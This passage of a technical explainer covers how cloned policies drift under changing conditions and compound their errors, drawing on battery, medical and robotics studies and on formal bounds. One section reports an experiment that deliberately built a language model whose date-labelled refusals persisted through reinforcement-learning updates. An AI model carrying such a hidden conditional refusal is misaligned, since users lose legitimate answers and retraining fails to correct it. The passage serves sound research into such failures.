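Now suppose the third year has negative prices, which never occurred in the first two, in 30% of its hours. The policy disagrees with the operator in 49% of those hours and, as before, in 9% of the others, so D3 is again 21%. The weight for a negative price would be 0.30/0, and the old data have no rows to apply it to. If the company overlooks this and averages over the rows it has, the reweighted disagreement is 9%, and the full 12-point difference appears to come from a change in the operator's rule. But the operator may always have intended to charge whenever prices were negative. The disagreement has not changed in the states that both periods share, and the company cannot tell from the old log what the operator's rule was for negative prices.

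A very small overlap hardly helps. Suppose 2 of 1,752 unseen training-period hours had very high prices, compared with 30% of later hours. Each of those 2 hours gets a weight of about 263, and together they determine 30% of the estimate. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, check for this problem in a related calculation with the effective sample size:

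$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the battery it is 22, so the 1,752 hours are worth only about 22 equally weighted ones.

Even with good overlap, the remainder doesn't prove that the operator changed. The grid company may have phoned more often in the third year. If the log leaves out the calls, the operator's rule appears to change even though the operator still responds to calls in the same way. A faulty meter or an ageing battery can have the same effect.

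A changed rule can also look like a change in states. If the operator keeps a reserve, the battery will more often be charged above 20%, so weighting by charge counts some of the new rule's effect as a change in states. The company should repeat the test using only prices, weather and calendar, which the operator can't influence. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) gives a finer split, into changes in baseline variables, changes in other inputs given the baseline, and changes in the outcome given both. It then estimates how much particular variables contribute. For the battery, weather and calendar could be the baseline, price and charge the other inputs, and the operator's action the outcome.

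### Evidence from medicine

Hospitals adopt new drugs, guidelines and equipment, so policies cloned from clinicians should match them less closely in later periods. Studies rarely measure this drop because many divide patients into training and test sets at random or otherwise without regard to date.

*Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) trains a policy to copy clinicians' decisions about insulin infusions in intensive care. The data cover 376,310 decisions for 12,209 patients. After each blood glucose measurement, the policy predicts whether the clinician will leave the infusion alone, stop it or change its rate. The data are split by patient, with 80% of patients used for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The table gives results for the validation patients. A score of 1 means that the policy always gives an action a higher probability when the clinician took it than when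 the clinician did not, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Clinician's action | Score |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.824 |
| Stop the infusion | 0.942 |
| Decrease the rate | 0.912 |
| Increase the rate | 0.897 |

The average dose error was 0.611 units per hour, slightly more than 0.5, the smallest change the policy can choose. These figures correspond to D2 because the patients are new to the policy but the split does not separate earlier patients from later ones.

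Sun and Tang split intensive care stays for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, into 70% training, 15% validation and 15% test data. They don't mention ordering the stays by date, and they fitted a separate clone of the clinicians to each part. This suits their purpose of estimating the clinicians' action probabilities for off-policy evaluation. But a clone fitted to the test data can't show how well a clone fitted to earlier data would have matched the clinicians later.

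In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) cloned clinicians' decisions for sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis, and built treatment policies from the most frequent choices in each patient state. Because patients often stay on the same treatment, one decision tree predicts whether the doctor will switch and another predicts the new treatment. Testing the two predictions separately would also help on data from later periods. If doctors continued the same treatment in 90% of decisions but began choosing a newly introduced drug at every switch, overall agreement could fall by at most 10 points, while agreement on the treatment chosen at a switch could fall to zero.

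Choosing the policy with the best test result from many training runs makes later performance even harder to judge. According to *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021), the procedure for the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy trained by batch reinforcement learning, repeats the training 500 times, each time with a new split of the data, and keeps the policy with the best test result. By Li's rule of thumb for choosing among candidates, the best of 500 can look about 3.5 standard errors better than it is, even if medical practice doesn't change.

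Sepsis clones also match clinicians poorly to begin with. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) trained three clones from different random starting points and found that their predictions matched the actual doses poorly, particularly after several hours. The clones predicted intravenous fluids less well than vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), possibly because the amount of fluid depends more on the individual clinician. If so, a change of staff could raise D3 even without a new guideline.

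*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) includes tests of models trained on one collection of hospital records and applied directly to another. Moving to another hospital can change the patients, clinicians, equipment and record-keeping at once, so these tests are a poor substitute for testing on a later year of records from the same hospital.

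None of these studies reports a clone's agreement with clinicians before and after a given date. Chronological tests of policies cloned from clinicians are hard to find, and how much agreement differs between periods in medicine is largely unknown.

### Evidence from batteries and buildings

Energy studies more often test in date order. Yin and colleagues tested their battery policies on the year after the training data, October 2016 to September 2017. The policies' savings show that the clones were still useful that year, but we can't tell how much they had drifted because the study reports no results from an earlier period.

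Their experiments with substituted inputs say more about changed states, because the expert's settings stayed the same. Replacing the site's solar output badly hurt the policy from the quiet site, as described earlier. Replacing the electricity prices or the site's own electricity demand gave these shares of the perfect-foresight savings:

| Substituted input | Policy from the busy site | Policy from the quiet site |
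|---|---|---|
| German day-ahead prices from 2021 | 74–75% | 54–59% |
| Demand pattern from another site | 65–74% | 16–43% |

The ranges come from multiplying the new input by 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Both policies performed well on the 2021 prices, but Yin and colleagues had first rescaled those prices to the old tariff's range. The test therefore covers a new price pattern but only a moderate change in price level.

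An expert program with fixed settings can still appear to change its rule. The expert in Yin and colleagues' study knows future demand and solar output, but the policy does not. If these become harder to forecast, the expert will take a wider range of actions in the same recorded state. The reweighting test would attribute this to either a changed rule or an unrecorded cause, and here it would be an unrecorded cause.

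Chehade, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Should we use model-free or model-based control?*, tested battery controllers on later months, though none of the controllers imitates an expert. In one test, they trained on July 2017 and tested on July 2018. In another, they trained on July 2017 and tested on August 2017 for a different building, whose demand had shifted. Their costs imply the following shares of the savings possible with perfect foresight:

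| Controller | Tested on July 2018 | Tested on August 2017, shifted demand |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 83% | 84% |
| Optimisation with forecasts | 70% | 73% |
| Fixed price threshold | 66% | 54% |

By this measure, the optimiser did no worse with shifted demand, although Chehade and colleagues conclude that forecasting errors hurt it and that reinforcement learning is robust to the shift. The shift was also easy to handle, because demand adds an amount to their cost formula that the battery can't alter. The best schedule therefore depends only on prices, and a controller could ignore demand without doing any worse.

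Yin and colleagues mention a 2022 network that imitates an optimiser's heating and cooling schedules for buildings, but give no figures for how closely it matches the optimiser in later years. Trading studies usually test in date order, but tend to report returns rather than agreement with the expert. None of the chronological imitation tests described here reports agreement both before and after a change.

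### Inferring a slowly changing condition

Training can prepare a policy for change only if the change follows some pattern. Bhattacharyya, Chakrabarty and Banerjee (2026), in *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity*, estimate how actions affect later states without assuming that conditions stay constant. Their main guarantee concerns the error at the states and actions in the log, so it does not cover a later period, which would require further assumptions.

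COSPA, a batch reinforcement learning method from 2024, assumes that a hidden parameter z affects the rewards or the results of actions. The parameter stays fixed during a run and changes between runs in a way that depends on its earlier values. For a robot, z could be the wear on its joints. For the battery, if each run is one day, z could be the efficiency. The log must contain several long sequences of runs, called deployments, such as the histories of several batteries.

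COSPA first trains an encoder that turns each trajectory τ into a short list of numbers, intended to represent z. A second network summarises the past trajectories of a deployment as c. Given this summary, a classifier f has to pick the deployment's true future trajectory τ⁺ from among trajectories τ⁻ of other deployments. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(\tau^{+},c)}}{e^{f(\tau^{+},c)}+\sum_j e^{f(\tau^{-}_j,c)}}\right]$$

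With nine wrong candidates, random guessing gives a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, and near-certainty about the right one gives a loss of almost zero. Knowing how batteries work in general doesn't help pick the right one, because all the candidates are battery trajectories. The encoder has to represent what distinguishes one deployment from another, such as the battery's current efficiency.

COSPA then adds the inferred numbers to every state in the log and trains a policy on the extended states. The training rewards high estimated value and penalises departures from the recorded actions. Another network learns to predict the next run's numbers from those of previous runs. In use, COSPA encodes the most recent trajectories, predicts the numbers for the next run and passes them to the policy before that run begins.

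The table gives average rewards over 20 training runs for policies trained without z, with the true z, and with COSPA's estimate of z. Higher is better, and the scale differs between tasks.

| Task and what changes | Without z | True z | COSPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point on a line, position of the goal | −50.95 | −20.79 | −18.59 |
| Reaching a point on a circle, position of the goal | −52.34 | −31.48 | −36.39 |
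| Moving in wind, wind | 18.88 | 22.81 | 23.63 |
| Simulated "ant" robot, body weight | 2,797 | 2,750 | 3,104 |
| Simulated "ant" robot, leg length | 1,273 | 1,407 | 1,493 |
| Realistic simulated robot, weight | 17.19 | 18.71 | 18.13 |

COSPA had a higher average than the policy without z in every task, though for leg length the 95% confidence intervals overlap. When body weight varied, it also outperformed the policy that was given the true value, perhaps because it represents similar weights similarly. Its advantage depends on z being predictable. When z jumped to a random value more often, a method that infers z during the run did better.

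COSPA is designed to improve on the expert. In its experiments, the controller that produced the log did not know z, so a faithful clone would not need it either. The method would help imitation only if the expert responded to the hidden condition, for instance if the operator noticed the falling efficiency and traded less.

### Forecasting errors in what the policy observes

FORL addresses changes in sensors. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, assume that in run j the policy observes the true state plus an unknown offset:

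$$o_t = s_t + b^{\,j}, \qquad o_t - o_{t-1} = s_t - s_{t-1}$$

The second equation holds because the offset is constant within a run, so it cancels when we subtract one observation from the next. A charge meter with a constant offset therefore still measures changes in the level correctly. Suppose its reading rises during charging and then stops at 85%, although the policy still outputs the command to charge. The battery must be full, so the meter reads 15 points too low.

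FORL combines such clues with a forecast. Before a series of runs, a pretrained forecasting model called Lag-Llama uses past offsets to produce several forecasts of each run's offset. At the start of a run, FORL subtracts the average forecast from the observation. After a few steps, a diffusion model trained on the original log generates candidates for the true state that fit the recent actions and changes in observation. For each component of the state, FORL then uses the forecast that implies a value closest to any candidate. In the battery example, forecast offsets of −12, −14 and −20 would imply charges of 97%, 99% and 105%. The diffusion model's candidates are about 100%, so FORL uses 99%. An ordinary policy trained by batch reinforcement learning chooses the action from this corrected state, so the policy doesn't need retraining.

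Ada and colleagues tested FORL on simulated robots, taking the offsets from five sets of real-world time series. The table gives average scores for some of the tasks.

| Task | No correction | Forecast only | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 10.0 | 37.2 | 74.1 |
| Large maze | 3.5 | 7.1 | 38.8 |
| Kitchen tasks | 13.8 | 18.1 | 21.3 |
| Moving a cube | 0.1 | 5.2 | 45.7 |

The improvement was much larger in the mazes than in the kitchen. In a maze, bumping into a wall rules out most positions, and other tasks may offer fewer such clues. Without any past offsets, the diffusion model still had an average score 151% above that of the uncorrected policy. Even offsets a quarter of the usual size caused a sudden drop in the other methods' performance, while FORL's declined gradually.

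FORL needs a log recorded without offsets, and it assumes that rewards and the effects of actions stay the same. Its forecast also requires someone to reveal past offsets eventually, for example when a technician recalibrates the meter. The offsets in the experiments came from real data, but not from drifting sensors on real robots. If the operator has adopted a new rule, the policy will still choose the old action, even when the state has been corrected perfectly.

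### Retraining on recent data

The company can respond to change more simply, and with less knowledge of its cause, by regularly retraining the policy on the operator's most recent decisions. A short window of data provides few examples to learn from, while a long one includes decisions that no longer apply.

Suppose a window of n days produces a sampling gap of 3,600/n points, or 5 points for 720 days. Suppose also that conditions change steadily and outdated data add n/100 points.

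| Window | Too few examples | Outdated examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 600 days | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 1,200 days | 3 | 12 | 15 |

The sum A/n + Bn is smallest at n = √(A/B). If conditions changed four times as fast, the best window would be half as long, 300 days, and the total would be 24 points. The company doesn't know A and B, but it can compare several window lengths by walk-forward testing. Seasons complicate the choice because a 300-day window can leave out two months of winter.

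After a sudden change, a clone that takes the operator's most frequent action in each state adopts the new rule only once more than half of the relevant rows follow it. With a 600-day window, this takes about 300 days. Once the company notices the change, it could speed this up by deleting the old rows from the affected states, such as those with less than 20% charge, and keeping all other rows.

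The operator's incoming actions can reveal it. One standard method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up the evidence that disagreement has risen from 9% to 21%:

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \log\frac{P(\ell_t \mid 21\%)}{P(\ell_t \mid 9\%)}\right)$$

Each disagreement adds log(0.21/0.09), or 0.85, to the sum, and each agreement subtracts 0.14. While the true disagreement rate is 9%, the sum tends to fall back to zero. At 21%, it rises by an average of 0.066 an hour and reaches an alarm threshold of 5 after about three days. This assumes the hours are independent. If disagreements come in runs that inflate the variance 19-fold, as in the earlier example, the threshold has to be roughly 19 times as high to protect similarly against false alarms, and detection takes about two months.

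The right response to an alarm depends on its cause, which the alarm doesn't identify. If the charge meter is faulty, the company should repair it rather than retrain the policy, because retraining would teach the policy to rely on wrong readings. If new states have appeared, the company should add recent data and keep the old. It should discard old decisions only if the rule has changed.

Retraining the policy and detecting drift both require fresh decisions from the expert. Once the policy runs the battery alone, the log contains only the policy's actions, so cloning them adds no information about the operator. The company could let the operator take over on randomly chosen days, or ask what the operator would do in a sample of hours.

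### When every update comes a year late

Regular updates can succeed on each new period and still leave the policy unprepared for the next. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model with this flaw on purpose. They gave it multiple-choice science questions, each with a label for a year from 2024 to 2027. They first trained it by supervised learning to imitate a mixture of three policies:

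$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the question, y is the answer and wᵢ is the weight of policy i. The first policy answers questions labelled 2024 and refuses later ones, the second answers questions up to 2025, and the third answers questions up to 2026. They supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the training examples. Barzdukas and colleagues then updated the model by reinforcement learning, first on questions labelled 2025 and then on those labelled 2026.

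| Stage | Most frequent policy | Its share | Accuracy on 2027 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | Answers up to 2024 | 78% | 0% |
| After training on 2025 | Answers up to 2025 | 81% | 0% |
| After training on 2026 | Answers up to 2026 | 96% | 0% |

Each update improved accuracy on the year it covered. Training on 2025 questions did not move the model to the policy that answers up to 2026, although that policy earns the same reward on those questions as the policy that answers up to 2025. Barzdukas and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with fixed component policies, that among equally rewarded components, the one with the larger initial weight grows faster. The policy ending in 2025 started with three times the weight of the one ending in 2026.

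The failure on 2027 was built into the experiment, because all three policies refuse those questions and the updates mainly changed which policy the model followed. The result shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is. A related experiment shows that the model had the ability to answer. In that experiment, the same questions appeared under two labels, A and B. Training on the questions labelled A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

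Barzdukas and colleagues suggest giving models fewer inputs that indicate the date. For the battery, the hour and the day of the week are safe inputs because they recur. A policy that also received the calendar year could learn a separate rule for each year in the log, but it would have no rule for the year when the company uses it.

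## How small mistakes lead a policy into unfamiliar states

The battery policy will disagree with the operator more often once it runs the battery itself, even if the electricity market and the operator stay as they were in the first two years. This increase is called the feedback gap, and it is 12 points in the invented figures.

### From one mistake to the next

One night the policy fails to charge the battery, so it is empty at seven in the morning. This is rare in the log at that hour, so the policy is now more likely to make another mistake, such as charging at the high breakfast-time price. The charge level at noon is then even rarer in the log. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a robot whose slightly misaligned grasp leads to observations that the demonstrations don't contain.

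The cost depends on whether the policy gets back on course. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and the policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at every step where it is still on the expert's course. If a mistake costs only the step in which it happens, the policy loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average. If the policy never recovers from its first mistake, step t goes well only when all decisions up to then were correct, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. The average number of lost steps is then

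$$100 - \sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.99^t \approx 100 - 62.8 = 37.2$$

If each mistake costs ten steps before the policy is back on course, it loses about 9.

The horizon also matters more when recovery is impossible. With a 0.1% error rate and no recovery, the average loss is 4.9 steps in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200. Doubling the horizon almost quadruples the loss because there are twice as many chances to make a mistake, and each mistake spoils about twice as many steps on average. If each mistake affects only one step, the loss doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

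### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 bound generalizes this. Let J be a policy's expected total reward, where the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Let ε_t be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step t, measured in the states the expert reaches, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the run.

Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same states as the expert. The probability that it has made a mistake by step t is therefore at most ε₁ + … + ε_t. After a mistake it can lose at most 1 per step, so

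$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\varepsilon_j \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{H}(H-j+1)\,\varepsilon_j \;\le\; H^2\varepsilon$$

A mistake at step j counts H − j + 1 times because it can spoil that step and every later one.

For a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound on the loss is 100, which is the whole reward. The loss in the example was only 37 because the mistakes were spread evenly over the run. But a policy that always goes wrong in the first step, and would make no other mistakes in the expert's states, also has an average error rate of 1%. If it can't return to those states, it loses the reward for all 100 steps. This can happen with just three states (the start, on course and off course). Without further assumptions, we therefore can't derive a tighter bound from the average error rate on the expert's states.

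### Recoverability

Many mistakes are less serious. Let Q_E(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and letting the expert make all later decisions. The *recoverability parameter* is

$$\mu = \max_{s,a}\big[\,Q_E(s,\pi_E(s)) - Q_E(s,a)\,\big]$$

μ is the most that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For the battery, μ might be €200, whether the run lasts a week or a year, because the operator can restore the usual charge within a day. For a car beside a cliff, one wrong turn can lose the rest of the journey, so μ grows with the horizon.

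The policy's total loss is the sum of these costs over the states that the policy itself reaches, an identity that Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, use as their starting point. If the policy disagrees with the expert in a share D4 of those states, then

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \mu H D_4$$

With μ = 1 and 100 steps, the loss is at most 1 step if D4 is 1%, but it could be 30 steps if D4 is 30%. A small μ means the expert could recover, but the policy may not have learned how, because the log contains few recoveries if the expert rarely needs them. DAgger gets examples of recovery from the expert, and its guarantee is proportional to μH instead of H².

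### Why longer runs need not be harder to copy

The quadratic bound long seemed unavoidable for policies learned from a fixed log. Foster and colleagues show that it is often too pessimistic. They count the runs that contain any mistake rather than the average number of mistakes per step.

The argument is simplest when the expert and all candidate policies are deterministic, meaning that they always take the same action in the same state, and the expert's rule is one of the candidates. Suppose a candidate would disagree with the expert somewhere in a share p of the expert's runs. The probability that it nevertheless fits all n recorded runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits the whole log therefore satisfies

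$$p \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

This bound has the same right-hand side as the earlier bound on wrong decisions, but it is a stronger guarantee because p is the share of runs that contain any mistake. If the company knew only that 0.34% of individual decisions were wrong, as many as 34% of 100-step runs could contain a mistake.

The probability p that the policy and the expert disagree at least once in a run is the same whichever is in control, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. If a run's total reward lies between 0 and R, the policy can lose at most R after its first mistake, so its expected loss relative to the expert is at most pR.

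The log would probably rule out a policy like the one in the earlier example, although it remains possible. A candidate with a 1% error rate per step makes at least one mistake in 63% of 100-step runs, so it has only about a 0.004% chance of matching all ten recorded runs. Longer runs make a faulty candidate easier to detect, although they also give a mistake more time to do damage.

Neural networks usually produce probabilities rather than a single action. The log-probability of a run's actions is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss in effect fits the distribution of whole runs. For a deterministic expert among the candidates, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

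$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon does not appear directly, but it can enter through R or the number of candidates. The table shows the order of the loss, where c is the logarithm of the number of candidate rules for a single step.

| Reward | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total at most R, whatever the horizon | Rc/n | HRc/n |
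| Up to 1 in every step | Hc/n | H²c/n |

The top row applies to a robot that earns one point for finishing its task, and the bottom row applies to a battery that earns money every hour. Most neural policies use the same weights at every step, so the middle column applies to them. If the company trained a separate network for every hour of a run, each network would learn from only one decision per run, and the quadratic dependence would return.

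In general, no method can guarantee that the loss grows more slowly than linearly with H when each step can earn up to 1. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which the loss is at least proportional to H/n, even if the learner can question the expert and μ is 1. Questioning the expert can help more when each step has a separate rule.

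Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. They gave each clone the same network design as its expert and scaled rewards so that the maximum total did not increase with the length of the run. The clones' losses did not grow noticeably with the horizon. The loss did grow in a third task, closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert's rule, which has to be more complex for longer strings, so c grows with the horizon too.

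### Experts who act at random

An expert may take different actions in the same state. Counting the runs that contain a disagreement is then pointless, because even a perfect copy would often make different random choices. Foster and colleagues instead compare the distributions of whole runs, and their bound becomes roughly

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{R\log|\Pi|\log n}{n}$$

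Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the expected total reward. For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero and the first term disappears. Otherwise, the first term dominates when the log contains many runs, and halving it takes four times as many runs, while halving the second term takes twice as many.

If total reward is bounded by a constant, σ² is too, so the horizon still does not matter. But if each step can earn up to 1, σ can be as large as the horizon H, and the number of runs needed for a given loss can grow with H². Querying the expert does not remove this worst case. The growth is at most linear if no single action changes the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount in either direction.

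These results seem to conflict with those of Rajaraman and colleagues, who find that the expected shortfall for random experts falls almost in proportion to 1/N. Their figure averages over many possible logs, so clones that happen to do better than the expert offset clones that do worse. On any single log, every method has at least a one-in-eight chance of a loss of order σ/√n in some problems, according to Foster and colleagues.

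The task is harder if the company wants to copy the operator but not the operator's slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the recorded expert as a good policy with a share η of its decisions replaced by those of a random policy. The paper proves that the number of logged runs needed to match the good policy can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the learner knows η and the distribution of the slips. With η = 5% and 100 decisions per run, only 0.6% of the recorded runs contain no replaced decisions. If the learner can ask the same unreliable expert what to do in states the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds needed grows at most with the square of the horizon.

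### Exponential growth with continuous actions

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove a much worse result for continuous actions, such as forces. It holds even for systems that are stable both on their own and under the expert's control. Stable here means that if two copies of the system start slightly apart and receive the same inputs, the distance between them after t steps is at most Cρᵗ times the original distance, for constants C and ρ with ρ below 1.

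The result concerns *simple* policies. The average action of a simple policy varies smoothly with the current state and depends on nothing else, and any random variation around it is the same in all states. An ordinary network trained with squared error usually comes close to this description. For some stable systems, every method that returns a simple policy has an error in use of at least the order of

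$$\min\left\{1.05^H \varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

where ε_n is an error that cloning can achieve on the expert's own states with n recorded runs, and L and M limit how steep and how curved the policy may be. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,300 for 200.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the log. With one choice of constants, their states have two components, x₁ and x₂, and the policy supplies the inputs u₁ and u₂:

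$$\text{System A:}\quad x_1' = 1.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + u_1, \qquad x_2' = -0.3x_1 + 0.6x_2 + u_2$$

$$\text{System B:}\quad x_1' = -0.95x_1 + 0.3x_2 + u_1, \qquad x_2' = 0.6x_2 + u_2$$

Suppose x₁ is zero at the start of every recorded run. In both systems the expert chooses u₁ = −0.3x₂ and u₂ = 0. This keeps x₁ at zero and shrinks x₂ by 40% per step, so the two systems produce the same log.

A clone therefore cannot learn from the log how to respond if x₁ moves away from zero. The expert for system A would add −1.2x₁ to u₁, and the expert for system B would add 0.95x₁. Each response removes the deviation in one step in its own system. A smooth clone has to respond to small deviations with a·x₁ for some constant a, so every step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 + a in system A and by a − 0.95 in system B. The table gives the sizes of these factors.

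| Response a | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2, as expert A | 0 | 2.15 |
| 0.95, as expert B | 2.15 | 0 |
| 0, no response to x₁ | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| −0.125, a compromise | 1.075 | 1.075 |

The two factors always differ by 2.15, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.075 or more. Over 100 steps, a factor of 1.075 makes a deviation almost 1,400 times as large.

Both systems would settle if the policy supplied no input, but such a policy would not match the expert's recorded actions. In system A, a positive x₁ lowers x₂, which pulls x₁ back down. The clone cancels that pull by copying the expert's −0.3x₂.

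The full construction also ensures that a small deviation occurs. Half of its runs start in a separate region where the expert's action follows a complicated curve. The clone can learn that curve only approximately, and its error there moves x₁ away from zero.

This bound also applies to batch reinforcement learning if it learns from the expert's runs and returns a simple policy. Recorded rewards don't help choose a, because they are also the same in both systems. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger bound for systems that are stable only while the expert controls them. In these systems, the error can grow as 2ᴴ, up to a fixed limit, for every offline method and every type of policy.

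### Policies and logs that avoid exponential growth

A more complicated policy can handle systems A and B without knowing which one it controls, for example by using expert A's response in odd steps and expert B's in even steps. The correct expert's response removes the deviation, which grows at most 2.15-fold before that. This policy isn't simple because its action depends on the time as well as the state.

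Choosing between the two responses at random also works most of the time. After ten steps, the deviation remains with probability 1/1,024, but in that case it is about 2,100 times its original size. A policy could also infer from its first few steps which system it controls, or switch abruptly between the responses depending on the size of the deviation.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated version of their hard system. Ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. Diffusion policies did better, and action chunking reduced their errors further. Random inputs outperformed all the learned policies in the long run, because this system settles by itself.

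Better data can also remove the problem. If some recorded runs had started with a small non-zero x₁, the next state would have shown which system it was. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the expert stabilises the system and the recorded states spread widely enough in all directions, a smooth clone's error grows only in proportion to the horizon. One way to obtain such data is noise injection, which adds small random disturbances while the expert acts.

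### Why the two results are compatible

The guarantee of Foster and colleagues requires the policy to match the expert's actions exactly in most runs. This is realistic if the choices are charge, hold and discharge. With continuous actions, the policy differs from the expert at practically every step, for example by charging at 63.26 kilowatts when the expert charges at 63.27. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a smooth curve from n exact points. The error can be as small as about 1/n, yet the probability of an exact match is zero. The share p of runs with a mistake is then 100%, so the bound pR equals the whole reward, which is true but provides no useful information.

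When actions are discrete, the main risk is a rare mistake that can do only limited harm. Continuous actions always contain small errors, so the risk depends on whether the system enlarges them. Rounding the actions to the nearest 10 kilowatts would make it possible to match the expert exactly, but it introduces an error that can also grow exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) is an attempt to connect the theories of discrete and continuous actions by rounding actions while controlling that error.

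Exponential growth is a worst case, and continuous actions don't always lead to it. The walking robot in the experiments of Foster and colleagues has continuous actions, and its clones' losses did not grow with the horizon. A further result of Simchowitz and colleagues gives a condition that rules out such growth. If the system remains stable under the clone's control, the loss is at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+L)$$

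times the sum of the clone's errors along the expert's runs. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, this factor is 30 for any horizon.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. If the system is stable under the expert's control, the expert can correct a disturbance, but, as with recoverability, the clone may not be able to. A clone that destabilises the system keeps creating larger disturbances.

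### A small trader and a robot arm

The feedback gap therefore depends on how strongly a policy's actions affect its later inputs. As a simple model, let d be the distance between the policy's state and the expert's. Every step adds a new error of 0.01 and multiplies the existing distance by a factor g:

$$d_{t+1} = g\,d_t + 0.01$$

| Factor g | Distance after 100 steps | What happens to an error |
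|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | It has disappeared by the next step |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | It fades |
| 1 | 1.00 | It remains |
| 1.05 | 26.1 | It grows |

The factor is zero for a policy that sees only past prices and places orders too small to move the market. It gets the same inputs as the expert whatever it bought yesterday, so the feedback gap is also zero. A bad trade still loses money, but it doesn't make the next decision harder, so a policy with a 1% error rate doesn't become less accurate because of its earlier mistakes. Most of the disagreement in a later year must then come from overfitting, missing information or a changed market.

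Even when the market doesn't react to the policy's trades, the gap can reappear if the policy's inputs include its current holdings, because a mistaken purchase changes those holdings until the policy sells. If the inputs include its previous action, the policy could even repeat its first trade indefinitely, like the cloned driver that kept braking at a green light.

The battery is an intermediate case. If we ignore losses, a one megawatt-hour shortfall in its charge stays the same size until the policy makes up for it, so g is 1 except at the charge limits, which can erase the difference.

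A robot arm's actions affect almost everything in its later camera images. Its factor g also depends on what the policy controls. Many policies output a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues point out that this controller makes the arm stable with respect to those commands, so the effect of one slightly wrong target fades. If the policy set the motor forces directly, a small constant error could keep accelerating the arm. Even with position control, objects that the arm disturbs may not return to where they were. If the gripper closes a few millimetres too far left and knocks over a cup, the arm soon recovers but the cup stays on its side.

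### When no candidate matches the expert

The logarithmic-loss result also requires the expert's rule to be among the candidate policies. A small network may be unable to reproduce a complicated optimisation program, however long the log is. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the horizon again affects the error when the expert's rule is not among the candidates.

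Suppose the company has to choose between two imperfect candidates for copying a deterministic expert in runs of 100 steps. Candidate A reproduces the expert perfectly in 99% of runs, but in the other 1% it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only 0.01. Candidate B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.96 at every step of every run. Their average logarithmic losses per run are

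$$\text{A:}\;\; 0.01 \times 100 \times (-\log 0.01) \approx 4.6, \qquad \text{B:}\;\; 100 \times (-\log 0.96) \approx 4.1$$

Behaviour cloning would select policy B, which makes at least one mistake in 98% of runs. This is because the logarithmic loss penalises policy A's rare failures at each of the 100 steps, even though a run can go wrong only once.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this problem affects every method that adds up a separate loss for each step, not only those that use the logarithmic loss. For each such method, there are tasks in which the squared distance between the clone's runs and the expert's is at least of order H times that of the best candidate. In their construction, however, the best candidate is exponentially close to the expert. A method that compares the probabilities of whole runs avoids the factor H, but it requires an optimisation too difficult to be practical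 for large networks.

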